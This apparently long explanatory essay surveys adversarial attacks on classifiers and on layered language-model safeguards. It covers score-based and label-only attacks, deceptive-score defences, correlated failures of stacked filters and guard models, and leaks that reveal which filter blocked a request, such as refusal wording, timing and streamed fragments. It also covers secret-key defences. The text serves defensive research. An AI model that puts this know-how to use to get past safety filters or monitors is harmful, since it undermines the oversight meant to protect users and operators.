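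In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) ran Square Attack on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 of the colour range (about 13/255). With at most 1,000 queries per image, the attack succeeded 99.47% of the time. Successful attacks took 134 queries on average, less than a two-thousandth of the number needed to estimate one full gradient.

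### Following the boundary with labels alone

The marketplace tells the seller only whether it accepted her picture, so she can't measure a slope directly. She can measure a distance, though. For an alteration pattern d, let

$$g(d)=\min\{r>0 : f(x+r\,d)\neq y\}$$

where f is the label the system returns and y is the correct one. This is how strongly she must apply d before the label changes. Suppose the full-strength pattern gets the picture accepted. She tries half strength, and if the site refuses that, three-quarters. Each upload halves the remaining uncertainty, so ten of them locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the starting range. She now has a number that gets smaller as her pattern improves, and she can search for a better pattern much as she would with scores.

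One family of attacks uses patterns in which every colour value moves up or down by the same amount. RayS, from 2020, starts by moving them all up. It reverses the direction for the first half of the values and keeps the reversal if the boundary gets closer. It then does the same with the second half, followed by quarters, eighths and smaller blocks. A later attack, ADBA, uses fewer queries by trying two candidate patterns at the same strength and comparing their distances to the boundary more closely only if both change the label.

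DPAttack, the attack proposed in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack*, starts with a better pattern than ADBA does. Without using any queries, it measures how much the coarse and fine detail varies across the photograph and puts more of the alteration where the variation is greatest. On ResNet-50, the median distance to the boundary along this first pattern was 0.069 of the colour range, compared with 0.339 for ADBA's. With a budget of 0.05, many pictures are nearly adversarial before the search begins.

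The study ran these attacks on ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet photographs and that budget. It also included HopSkipJump, an older method that samples random points near the boundary to estimate which way the boundary faces. The success rates were:

| Query limit per picture | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
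| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DPAttack's inventors ran all the comparisons and may not have found the best settings for the competing attacks. Still, this classifier has no defence, and a developer who tested it only with HopSkipJump could have reported that label-only attacks fail 79% of the time. One who used ADBA but stopped after 50 queries could have reported almost the same failure rate.

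With a limit of 5,000 queries, DPAttack's median was 39 queries, but its average was 180 because a few pictures took far longer than the rest. The slowest pictures took even longer on a bigger CLIP-type model, which matches pictures to descriptions. On that model, DPAttack succeeded on 78.5% of pictures within 1,000 queries and on all of them within 40,000, with a median of 103 and an average of 1,555.

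### Noise and false scores

A service that has to return scores can make them less useful to attackers. The simplest way is to add random noise, either to the picture before classification or to the scores afterwards. In Javeri and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, noise in the picture reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99.38% to 80.52%, and noise in the scores reduced it to 64.09%. Both kinds also lowered ordinary accuracy by up to a percentage point. If the noise is fresh each time, an attacker can repeat a query and average the answers. Averaging a hundred answers cuts the noise to a tenth, so the protection only increases the number of queries needed for each step of the attack.

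Other defences return systematically wrong scores without changing the top label. A 2022 defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers divides the possible margins into intervals and reverses the order within each one. These margins use raw scores, which can be well above 1. With intervals of length 6, the service reports a true margin of 11 as 7 and a true margin of 7 as 11. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 11 to 7 sees the reported margin rise and discards her progress.

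An attacker can respond by seeking higher margins instead of lower ones, so the defence's makers produced a second version in which the reported margin follows a wave. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) attacked both versions with a modified Square Attack that switches between seeking lower and higher margins after 23 tries without progress. On one ImageNet classifier, accuracy under attack fell from 73.4% to 22.2% for the first version and from 52.4% to 36.8% for the second.

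Their own defence is meant to mislead an attacker whichever way she searches. It cuts each interval into narrow strips and uses two formulas in alternate strips. If b is the bottom of the interval, τ its length and h a number between 0 and 1, the reported margin is one of

$$M_{\text{up}}=b+h\tau+(1-h)(M-b),\qquad M_{\text{down}}=b+h\tau-h(M-b)$$

The first formula gives a lower value when the true margin falls, while the second gives a higher one. With the tested settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, suppose an attacker's picture has a true margin of 10.9, which the service reports as 11.23. She finds a change that lowers the true margin to 9.1. That value is in a strip where the service uses the second formula, so she sees 6.87 and keeps the change. Her next improvement lowers the true margin to 8, but the service reports 9.2, so she rejects it. She will reject any other improvement too, unless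 it is large enough to reach the next interval.

Fu and colleagues considered choosing between the formulas at random, but an attacker could repeat a query until she had seen both values and then trust the larger one. They estimate that this would take five queries on average when the two formulas are equally likely, but the correct figure is three. Because of this weakness, they recommend the fixed strips, and argue that an attacker can't tell which formula produced a given answer.

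The formulas imply that she can, if she knows τ and h. For true margins between 6 and 12, the first formula gives at least 7.8 and the second at most 7.8. A reported 6.87 must therefore come from the second, so the true margin is 6 + (7.8 − 6.87)/0.3 = 9.1. She can correct every answer this way and run the ordinary Square Attack, which left the undefended classifier with 1.6% accuracy. Fu and colleagues didn't test this attack, so the strength they report for the defence depends on τ and h staying secret.

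The paper tests four variants of Square Attack, which differ in how they accept or reject changes, on 1,000 photographs and three classifiers. The query limit was 2,500, or 1,500 in a second set of tests with a different distance measure. The most damaging variant sometimes accepted a worse picture to escape traps. It left the first classifier with 60.9% accuracy, which the paper presents as the defence's worst case. Without the defence, the same variant left that classifier with 58.1% accuracy, so the attack is weak and the defence added only 2.8 points against it.

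Gradient confusion, a defence by Javeri and colleagues, computes the true gradient for each query and then adjusts the returned scores so that the gradient an attacker would infer points in a different direction. The top label stays the same, and the extra computation adds about 15% to the time per answer. The team tested the defence against four score-based attacks with a limit of 1,000 queries. Square Attack's success rate fell from 99.38% to 30.71% on CIFAR-10, and from 97.90% to 33.83% on ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier.

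The paper's two adaptive tests were less demanding than the word "adaptive" suggests. One averaged ten answers to each query, which helps against noise, but gradient confusion gives the same answer every time, so averaging has no effect. The other reversed direction when it got stuck, like the attack on the 2022 defence. Against ViT-B/16, the tests succeeded on 24.04% and 30.12% of pictures, both below the 33.83% for ordinary Square Attack, although the paper doesn't state whether the adaptive tests used the same distance measure.

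A higher query limit might also have changed the result. In a trace of ten CIFAR-10 pictures, the angle between the false gradient and the true one averaged about 25° to 28°. For a small random change, the chance that the true and reported margins move in opposite directions is that angle divided by 180°, or about 16% at 28°. An attacker who judges five changes out of six correctly still makes progress, though more slowly than before, and neither paper shows what happens after a few thousand more queries.

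Neither paper tested surrogates or label-only attacks. Javeri and colleagues focus on score-based attacks because these are generally stronger, which is true when the defence has not altered the scores. Fu and colleagues exclude label-only attacks from their scope and acknowledge that their defence has no effect on them. The same must be true of gradient confusion, since it never changes the top label. An attacker facing either defence can ignore the scores and use DPAttack, which fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 97.5% of pictures with the same perturbation budget and 1,000 queries. The attacker could also train a surrogate on the labels, which are as accurate as they would be without the defence.

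These defences may still be worth having for a service that must publish scores, because they take away the attacker's easiest method. But a success rate of about 30% against score-based attacks doesn't support a general claim of black-box robustness.

### What slows an attacker down

Queries cost money and take time, and a service may notice a long run of similar ones. Square Attack and DPAttack start again with every picture, so a seller with fifty gun photographs has to run the attack fifty times. An attacker who uses a surrogate makes most of her queries once, to train it. Papernot and colleagues trained one with 800 queries and used it to build 10,000 adversarial examples. A limit of 100 queries per picture would hardly hinder such an attacker, but a limit of 100 per account would, unless she had many accounts.

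Adversarial training is a more serious obstacle because it removes many of the adversarial examples the attacker is looking for. Papernot and colleagues trained one digit classifier on alterations of size 0.3, and surrogate examples of that size fooled it only 1.31% of the time. The protection depended heavily on the size used in training. When they trained on alterations of 0.15 and attacked with 0.3, the surrogate attack succeeded 38.54% of the time. A one-step attack using the target's own gradient succeeded only 10.12% of the time, so the weaker training had partly masked the gradient.

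DPAttack faced the same obstacle a decade later. With 1,000 queries per picture, its better version succeeded on 50.5% of pictures against an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier and on 22.5% against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. RayS and ADBA came within about six percentage points of it on both classifiers, so a more efficient search helped much less here than it had at low query limits on the ordinary ResNet-50.

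## Information that leaks from inside a system with several filters

The attacks so far dealt with one classifier that gave one answer. The marketplace has two filters in a row, and a seller who gets a refusal would want to know which filter was responsible. Stage feedback is intermediate information that reveals which component rejected an input. With it, an attacker can sometimes complete in a few hours a search that would otherwise be infeasible.

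### A million tries or two thousand

Suppose the second filter reads the listing's title instead of the photograph. The seller has a large stock of altered photographs and reworded titles, and each filter passes 1 in 1,000 of the items it checks. On each try, she picks a photograph and a title at random.

If a try succeeds with probability p, she needs 1/p tries on average. When the site answers only "accepted" or "refused", she learns something useful only when both parts pass at once, so the average is

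$$\frac{1}{p_1p_2}=\frac{1}{0.001\times 0.001}=1{,}000{,}000$$

With stage feedback she can deal with one filter at a time. She changes the photograph until the refusals start coming from the title filter, which takes 1,000 tries on average. Then she keeps that photograph and changes only the title:

$$\frac{1}{p_1}+\frac{1}{p_2}=1{,}000+1{,}000=2{,}000$$

(The exact average is 1,999, because the title uploaded with the first good photograph might pass too.) If the site ran both filters on every upload and reported each result, she could vary the photograph and title together and finish in about 1,500 tries. At one upload a second, a million tries take eleven and a half days and 2,000 take 33 minutes. A third filter of the same kind would raise the blind search to a billion tries but the guided one to only 3,000.

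Wi-Fi routers had this flaw in Wi-Fi Protected Setup, which let a device join a home network with an eight-digit PIN. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011), the router's reply to a wrong PIN showed whether the first four digits were right. The last digit is a checksum that anyone can calculate from the others, so an attacker needed at most 10,000 tries for the first half and 1,000 for the second. CERT compares these 11,000 tries with the 100 million possible eight-digit numbers, but the checksum alone reduces that to 10 million, and the leak reduces it from there to 11,000. One manufacturer, Technicolor, locked its routers for five minutes after five wrong guesses, and found that all 11,000 tries would take nearly eight days. At the same rate, trying every PIN on a router that didn't leak would have taken almost twenty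 years.

An attacker can change one half of a PIN without affecting the check on the other, but content filters are seldom so separable. If both of the marketplace's filters check the photograph, any change the seller makes to pass the second may cause the first to reject it. If nine in ten changes do so, she has to keep going back to the last photograph that passed the first filter, and the second stage takes about 10,000 tries instead of 1,000. If every change is equivalent to submitting a new random photograph, stage feedback saves a random searcher no tries, because each one still has a one-in-a-million chance of passing both filters. A more methodical attacker could still use the feedback to learn which changes cause each filter to reject the photograph.

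The million also depends on independence: whether a candidate passes one filter must have no bearing on whether it passes the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the chance of passing both when that isn't so:

$$P(\text{both})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the two filters' decisions. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. For two filters that each pass 1 in 1,000 candidates, the formula gives these averages for an attacker who has no stage feedback:

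| Correlation ρ | Average tries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in a test, removes nine-tenths of the protection. At a correlation of 0.5, the blind search is as quick as the guided search was against independent filters, and stage feedback would add little to help the attacker.

### Do layered filters fail together?

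Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this on language models. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small, rather old model with weak safety training. Two safeguards checked for statistically odd text, and two were probes that read the model's internal activations. A fifth was a guard model, a separate language model that classifies requests and replies as safe or unsafe. The last two were an instruction that encouraged refusals and a component that took a vote over altered copies of each request. The attacker knew which defence was in place and tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests.

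Without any safeguard, the main attack succeeded 74% of the time. Against each safeguard alone, except the guard model, it succeeded 65% to 75% of the time. A developer who assumed the layers failed independently would multiply those six rates and expect an attack on all six layers together to succeed about 14% of the time. The team's attack on the six-layer stack succeeded 57% of the time.

Multiplying the six layers' attack success rates goes wrong mainly because most of the layers had almost no effect. Six layers that did nothing would each show a 74% success rate, and 0.74 multiplied by itself six times is 16%. The calculation counts the model's own resistance six times, once for each layer. Counting only the requests that got past all six layers in separate attacks gave a more careful estimate of 47%, but this still overstated the system's robustness.

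Those separate attacks used a different prompt for each safeguard, so they show whether the same requests are vulnerable, but the correlation formula depends on whether two filters miss the same prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also gave all the safeguards the same 800 prompts. Four of the seven left the model's own reply unchanged on at least 770 of them. The guard model blocked 786.

Safeguards can fail on the same requests without sharing a weakness, because some requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the defense. For pairs of safeguards without the guard model, the correlation between the requests that got through ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But when the team attacked the undefended model twice, the two sets of successes had an average correlation of 0.62. The study therefore can't attribute the common failures to the filters' designs. Whatever the cause, the failures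 are correlated, so a developer who multiplies the rates at which attacks get past each filter will get the wrong combined rate.

With the guard model included, the full stack let through 2.3% of attacks, compared with 3% for the guard model alone, too small a difference to be meaningful in 300 attempts. A second type of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the guard model 19% of the time. The full stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, although the individual safeguards, each tested alone, had refused only 60 between them. It refused 398 of 400 harmless requests in another set.

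The team chose Vicuna because it fails often enough to give sufficient data on joint failure, so the percentages won't carry over to current systems. On a second, better-trained model, the six-layer stack still let through 6.3%, compared with the 1.3% estimated from separate attacks.

A filter can also fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested four text filters on 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness. The model answered 340 of the softest versions and 12 of the bluntest. One of the filters, Llama Guard 3, flagged 15% of the softest versions and 94% of the bluntest, so it worked worst on the versions the model answered most often. Of the 344 requests that the model refused in blunt form but answered in soft form, Llama Guard 3 missed 321, and the best of the four filters missed 153.

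### What an attacker can see

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker's access to a layered system along two axes, separability and opacity. Separability is how far the attacker can examine one component apart from the rest. In a separable system, she can send an input straight to any component. In a semi-separable system, every input has to go through the whole pipeline, but she can tell which component blocked it. In an inseparable system, she learns only that the input was blocked. Opacity describes how much she can see of each component. At the black-box end she gets a yes or no from each filter, and at the white-box end she gets its scores and gradients. The attackers in the image studies who saw scores but no gradients would fall in between.

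Confidence scores make a component less opaque. If each filter returns a score, the seller learns which filter refused her photograph and how close it came to passing, so she can use Square Attack or a gradient estimate against one filter at a time. An honest seller would have little need for the scores, but a business that buys the filtering service might need them if it sets its own cut-off or sends borderline cases to a human moderator.

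Refusal messages and the other signals below make a system more separable. Several AI companies tell their customers when a filter has intervened. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, its API marks a reply that a classifier has stopped and gives a category and an explanation. Developers use the mark to send the request to a fallback model. If a filter blocks a customer's innocent question, the website owner wants to know, and a uniform refusal would leave her unsure whether a filter was the cause.

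Evaluators also use such marks. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that supervise language models, counts a filter block as a verdict that the content is harmful, but excludes refusals written by the model itself because they contain no clear verdict. The mark for a block differs between Gemini, Grok and Claude. The team hadn't stored Claude's mark in one part of the data, so they identified those blocks by their empty replies.

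An attacker can often tell a filter's block from a model's refusal even when the response isn't officially marked as either. A filter tends to repeat the same refusal word for word, while a model phrases each one afresh. In *Behind the Refusal*, Hackett and Garraghan (2026) started with no knowledge of the system and separated the two using differences in wording, response times and the technical details of web replies. On new requests, their method had an average F1 score of 98%, where F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases found. Mindgard, a company that took part in the research, adds in its summary, also titled *Behind the Refusal* (2026), that the team tested 162 combinations of filter, blocking style and model, and needed 40 requests to profile each one. The researchers assembled those combinations themselves, so the method might work less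 well against a company that had disguised its filters.

Response time can reveal which filter refused a request, because an early refusal skips the later work. If the marketplace's first filter takes a tenth of a second and the second takes half a second, a quick refusal came from the first. Timing is a noisy signal, though, and Mindgard found it less reliable than wording or web details, partly because a language model with no filter may also give a short, and therefore quick, answer to a harmful request. The marketplace can hide the difference by running both filters on every upload, even after the first has refused it. Accepted uploads go through both filters anyway, so they need no extra work, but honest sellers wait longer for a refusal. With a language model, the company would have to generate a full reply to each refused request and then discard it. Since replies differ in length,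 making all response times exactly equal would mean delaying every reply for as long as the slowest one takes.

Partial output is the start of a reply that a filter then cut off. It reveals that the request got past the input filter and the model, and that the output filter stopped the reply. The attacker also gets whatever text came before the cut. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* shows a response format that returns a fragment of text together with the stop. A company can avoid this by holding back the reply until the filter has checked all of it, but people like to watch an answer appear as the model writes it. Microsoft announced an option for its Azure OpenAI service that shows text immediately and filters it in parallel, which is faster but weakens the checking of output as it appears.

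Some companies offer a filter as a separate service or publish it for anyone to download. If the pipeline uses the same filter or a closely related one, an attacker can practise on it without having to get past the other layers. She may not need to be told which filter a system uses, because *Peering Behind the Shield* (2026) describes a test that identifies the filter behind an AI agent from its responses, with perfect accuracy in several scenarios involving four open-source filters. Restricting access to a filter, however, would deprive small websites of a cheap way to screen what their users post, and outside researchers of the chance to find its faults.

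Blocks by a monitor that stores past uploads leak something else, since they may tell the seller that the site has noticed her.

### Spam scores in email headers

Companies can also leave scores where they don't expect an attacker to look. Proofpoint Email Protection, which filters companies' mail, wrote spam scores into email headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, an attacker could collect those scores, train a copycat classifier on them and use what it revealed to write emails that score well. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, links the case to a talk at the 2019 DerbyCon security conference.

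A sender doesn't normally see the headers that a recipient's mail system adds. But when an email went to an address that didn't exist, some mail systems sent back an error message with the scores still attached. The attacker could therefore send emails to made-up addresses and read the scores.

Proofpoint accepted in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) that all versions of the product were affected, but rated the flaw as minor, at 3.7 out of 10. The leaked number was an interim score that the product did not use directly to block spam, and it played no part in detecting viruses. Proofpoint changed its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also used a newer scoring engine that updated constantly and separately for each recipient.

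These are reasonable points about how much damage a copy could do and how quickly it would go out of date, but they don't rule out making one. An interim score is also useful to an attacker if it tends to rise and fall with the final decision, even if the product never acts on it directly. The database entry doesn't include how many unwanted emails got through, so the case is evidence of a leak and a workable way to exploit it, but not of how much harm resulted.

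Customers would have lost little if the scores had been hidden. Proofpoint writes that they mostly used the header to see scores in other software, and that removing it did not affect the filtering. Its main recommendation was that customers set the product to reject mail for non-existent addresses, which would stop the error messages and let them keep the scores for their own staff.

### What the STACK experiment leaves open

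McKenzie and colleagues built a pipeline with an input filter, a language model and an output filter, and attacked it with requests for seriously dangerous information. A standard attack had a 0% success rate. An attack tailored to the pipeline succeeded 71% of the time when the attacker could see which stage blocked a request. An attack developed on a different pipeline and then used on this one succeeded 33% of the time.

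The 71% comes from the best of four versions of the attack, so a persistent attacker might achieve it, but a typical attempt would do worse. On the other hand, the team had made the filters so strict that they refused 15% of harmless requests, more than most companies could tolerate. The 33% for the transfer attack is probably a little too high. To save time, the team picked the most promising versions by checking them against the target's individual filters, which an attacker who sees only the whole pipeline couldn't do. They argue that such an attacker could test versions on the full pipeline instead, though the search would be harder.

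The rise from 0% to 71% can't be attributed to stage feedback alone, because the standard and tailored attacks differed in their method, their computing budget and the information they used. The standard attack was never designed to get past filters and would have ignored stage feedback if it had received any. The 33% result doesn't isolate the effect of stage feedback either, because that attack received none from the target but had complete access to a substitute pipeline.

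To isolate the leak's effect, an experimenter would attack the same pipeline with the same requests, query budget and computing time, and change only the reply to a failed attempt. One group of attackers would learn which component had refused, while the other would see an identical refusal every time. Both groups should have equal time to design the best attack they can for their own conditions. If they shared a program written around stage feedback, it would do poorly without that feedback and make the leak look more valuable than it is. The experimenter would also repeat the runs from different random starts, because the four versions of the STACK attack varied a good deal.

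The experimenter should also report success at several query budgets, because a test with a single budget could make the same leak look decisive or harmless. In the example with a photograph and a title, an attacker with 2,000 tries has about a 59% chance of success with stage feedback and a 0.2% chance without it. With five million tries, both chances are above 99%.

### Uniform refusals and equal timing

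McKenzie and colleagues recommend that companies make all refusals look alike, for example by having the language model write a refusal when a filter has blocked the request. They also recommend running every stage regardless of earlier results, so that response times don't reveal which stage blocked the request. When they wrote in 2025, Claude Opus 4 reported which component had blocked a request, and an attacker could infer the same information for GPT-5.

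These measures don't change the strength of any filter. In the worked example, each filter still passes 1 in 1,000 candidates, and the pair that gets a gun photograph onto the site still exists. The seller takes longer to find it, up to 500 times longer if the filters are independent. Against an attacker who pays for each try or has a limited number of tries, this delay could easily be worth the inconvenience to honest users.

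The gain from a uniform refusal message will often be much smaller, because the seller can work out for herself which filter refused. She knows that the site accepts an ordinary photograph of a teapot, so if it refuses that photograph with one of her doubtful titles, the refusal must have come from the title filter. She finds a title that passes in about 1,000 tries, then finds a photograph the same way by pairing each candidate with the title "teapot". The total is about 2,000 tries, as it was when the site told her which filter refused. This method works whenever the filters read separate parts and she has a harmless version of each. A uniform reply would have made a real difference for a PIN, because nobody starts with a half that they know is right. The method also fails when the filters read the same photograph, but knowing which filter refused was already less useful in that case.

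Hiding one signal may leave another exposed. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) studied a different attacker, mainly one who watches encrypted traffic between other people and a language model. Another group had found that message lengths gave away information, and the companies fixed that, but the timing attack still worked. In the conference version of STACK, McKenzie and colleagues call a completely inseparable system "probably unrealistic", although they advise companies to get as close to one as they can.

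This hardly affects an attacker who develops her attack on another system. The STACK transfer attack made only 40 attempts per request on the target and didn't need to know which component had refused. To make transfer harder, the STACK paper suggests keeping the filters and closely related models private and training them on private data, so that they differ from anything an attacker can practise on.

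A company that hides from its users which stage refused a request should still record it, or it won't know which of its filters work. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, split the refusals of several protected language models into those that came from a filter and those that came from the model. This is easy to do, because a filter replaces the model's reply with a fixed text, which the developer can count. In one test with harmful requests sent as pictures of text, a system with a filter that reads images refused 100 out of 100, and a system with a text-only filter refused 91, so the two looked about equally safe. The image-reading filter made 99 of the first system's refusals, but the model itself made all 91 of the second's, because no part of the requests reached the text-only filter.

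## Whether a secret component stays secret

Uniform refusals and equal timing hide how a system handled one request. Many defences also need a component, such as a key or a preprocessing step, to stay secret for as long as the system is in use. Carlini and colleagues expect the maker of such a defence to justify the secret. They say it must be easy to replace, so that the maker can quickly generate a new one if it leaks, and impossible to extract, meaning that an attacker who queries the system should learn nothing about it.

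Unlike a password, the marketplace's resizing method is hard to replace because it is tied to the trained classifier. The rule about extraction is also hard to satisfy, since almost any component that affects a system's answers leaves some trace in them. Good ciphers satisfy it in practice because nobody knows a feasible way to work back from the messages to the key. Makers of classifier defences rarely have evidence that strong, and some simply assume that the attacker can't obtain the secret.

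### Fixed and fresh randomness

Carlini and colleagues' example of a bad secret is a random vector that the maker picks once and adds to every output. Suppose the attacker has a copy of the network but doesn't know the vector. She runs a picture through her copy and gets scores of (0.90, 0.10). She sends the same picture to the service and gets (0.95, 0.05). Then she subtracts:

$$(0.95,\,0.05)-(0.90,\,0.10)=(0.05,\,-0.05)$$

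After one query, the attacker knows the secret vector and can remove it from every later answer. The maker can replace the vector instantly, but the attacker needs only one more query to recover the new one. Some attacks work without recovering the vector at all. An attacker who estimates a gradient compares the scores for two versions of a picture, and a fixed offset cancels out of the difference.

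Now suppose the service draws new noise for every query, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The attacker learns little about the true score from a single answer of 0.95. Averaging 100 answers cuts the standard deviation to 0.05/√100 = 0.005, so she then knows the true score to within about 0.01. She still can't predict the noise in the next answer, because the service hasn't drawn it yet. There is no stored value to steal, so Carlini and colleagues accept this kind of secret as long as the distribution of the noise is public. But the attacker has still learned the score she wanted, so a secret can pass both tests and give little protection.

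### Three defences built on secrets

In *Blind Pre-Processing* (2018), Rakin, He and colleagues responded to Athalye and colleagues' attack on thermometer encoding by hiding the encoding step. Their preprocessing squeezes the colour values with a smooth function, takes the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, normalises the result, rounds it to 15 levels and encodes it. They proposed running these steps on a chip that works only with a key and whose circuits look the same whatever they compute.

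Rakin and colleagues let the attacker see the network's architecture, weights and gradients, the training algorithm, and the training images before and after preprocessing. She can't send new images through the hidden layer without the key, and she isn't allowed to approximate the layer's gradient. Under these rules, accuracy on attacked images of handwritten digits rose from 0% to 98.29% without adversarial training. The rules exclude the attack that had already broken thermometer encoding, so the result doesn't show whether that attack would still work.

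The secret also looks easy to extract. An attacker who has all 55,000 training digits before and after preprocessing could train a small network to imitate the hidden layer. She would then have a usable approximation without finding the key or opening the chip. If the preprocessing became known, the maker could switch to a different function, but would have to retrain the classifier.

AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, publish their algorithm and keep only a key secret. They cut each picture into square blocks, scramble every block in the same way and train the classifier on the scrambled pictures. They tested three ways of scrambling:

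- Pixel Shuffling rearranges the colour values within a block.
- Bit Flipping inverts half of the values, so that 0 becomes 255 and 10 becomes 245.
- FFX Encryption replaces half of the values with encrypted ones.

The key determines the new order or which half to change. On ImageNet, with blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, every attack in the main tests succeeded less than 7% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than two percentage points.

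AprilPyone and Kiya cite the two tests and write that the key passes both. They can make a new key instantly, but they have to retrain the model to use it, which is inconvenient for a small classifier and expensive for a large one. For extraction, they assume that the attacker has the model's weights but never sees an output produced with the correct key.

That assumption suits only one of the two uses they propose, in which a customer supplies the key along with each picture and an attacker without the key gets useless answers. In the other, which they suggest for self-driving cars, the provider stores the key and applies it to every picture, so anyone who can submit a picture gets an answer produced with the correct key. Pixel Shuffling and Bit Flipping don't change the size of an alteration, so someone using Square Attack would face something close to an ordinary classifier and could ignore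 the key. The study didn't test this, because its black-box attackers all used their own keys.

Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, tried to prove that their defence is secure. They train many classifiers, each of which sorts pictures into two groups of classes. For each classifier, a coin flip puts each class in one group or the other, so one classifier might learn to separate cats, ships and frogs from everything else. Each class then has its own pattern of group memberships across the classifiers. Given a new picture, the system collects the classifiers' answers and returns the class with the closest pattern, or no label if none is close enough. The attacker knows the training data and method but not the coin flips, and she sees only the final label. Her attack fails if the system returns no label.

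With many classifiers, a single vote rarely changes the final label. The proof uses this to show that a batch of answers almost never reveals anything about one classifier's coin flips. This nearly meets the rule about extraction, but only for an attacker who chooses all her queries in advance. The proof also assumes, roughly, that no permitted alteration fools nearly all of the classifiers that the coin flips could produce. Shi and colleagues tested this assumption but did not prove it. On CIFAR-10 it held for most pairs of classes, but many pictures were vulnerable when the attacker wanted the label "frog".

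Shi and colleagues exclude attackers who make tens of thousands of queries one after another, each based on the previous answer. They believed such attacks needed at least 10,000 queries. DPAttack usually needs far fewer against an undefended classifier, so the exclusion now covers attackers with fairly modest resources. The ensemble might well be harder to attack than an undefended classifier, but the proof doesn't show that it is. If the coin flips leaked, the maker would have to retrain every classifier in the ensemble.

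### Why a huge number of keys proves little

Rakin and colleagues calculate that their hidden layer has about 9 × 10^77 possible keys and conclude that an attacker could not break it in a limited time. The figure is 2^259, which their formula gives for a layer with 256 inputs and a single logic gate. Nobody could try every key, but the number of keys measures security only if the attacker has no better method. To fool a classifier, an attacker needs only one altered picture that gets the wrong label, not the key, and the same picture may work under a great many keys.

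For example, AprilPyone and Kiya tested Bit Flipping on CIFAR-10 with a standard gradient attack in which the attacker knew the model's weights and used her own key in place of the correct one. A larger block has more colour values, so it allows more keys. The counts below are the number of ways to choose half the values in a block.

| Block size | Colour values per block | Possible keys | Attack success with the attacker's own key |
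|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 12 | 924 | 9.62% |
| 4 × 4 | 48 | 3.2 × 10^13 | 4.64% |
| 8 × 8 | 192 | 3.6 × 10^56 | 84.34% |
| 16 × 16 | 768 | 4.5 × 10^229 | 98.98% |

The version with the most possible keys gave almost no protection. The attacker had almost no chance of guessing the key, but pictures she altered using a wrong key still fooled the model.

At the 4-by-4 size, where a wrong key was not good enough, AprilPyone and Kiya searched for a better one. They started from a random key, swapped two of its entries at a time, and kept a swap if it improved the model's accuracy on a batch of 128 pictures. Ten rounds take about 11,000 swaps, far fewer than the 32 trillion possible keys. With the resulting key, the attack succeeded 77.76% of the time. The search worked because the attacker can tell when part of the key is right, much as in the attack on router PINs. A good cipher doesn't allow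 this, because a key with one wrong digit produces gibberish.

AprilPyone and Kiya point out that the search requires the model's weights. It failed against the other two methods, and the attack succeeded only 3.70% of the time against Pixel Shuffling and 3.27% against FFX Encryption. By their count, FFX Encryption has the same number of keys as Bit Flipping, so the number of keys can't explain the difference in results. FFX Encryption also uses a password, and they let the attacker assume any password because they say it makes no difference. But the password affects how the method encrypts each value, so a wrong one may have made the search fail. A better search might succeed against either method.

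The secret behind each classifier in Shi and colleagues' ensemble is much smaller. CIFAR-10 has ten classes. Once an attacker has chosen a picture and the wrong label she wants, there are only 2^8 = 256 ways to divide the other eight classes between the two groups. She could train a classifier for each division and look for an alteration that fools most of the 256, without learning which ones the ensemble uses. Shi and colleagues assume, without proof, that no such alteration exists. The protection is meant to grow with the number of classes, so ten classes is an unfavourable case for the defence.

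### A secret signature that attackers can estimate

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, set a trap for attackers by training weaknesses into a classifier, in the form of small patterns that reliably cause a particular wrong label. An attacker's search tends to find these planted weaknesses first because they are easier to exploit than the natural ones. Pictures that exploit them produce characteristic activity inside the network, called a signature, and a detector rejects any picture whose activity is too similar to it. When set to reject 5% of ordinary pictures by mistake, the detector caught at least 94% of the adversarial examples from each of six standard attacks.

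In the basic threat model, the attacker can read the classifier's parameters but cannot access the detector. Shan and colleagues write that if the detector is compromised, its owner can reset both the detector and the trap.

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, first attacked the defence with the signature in hand. He alternated between steps that fooled the classifier and steps that evaded the detector, and the detector caught none of the resulting pictures, even when set to reject 10% of ordinary ones. He then considered an attacker who doesn't know the signature. She can run an ordinary attack on many pictures x₁, …, xₙ and average the network's activity on the results:

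$$\tilde\phi=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h\big(A(x_i)\big)$$

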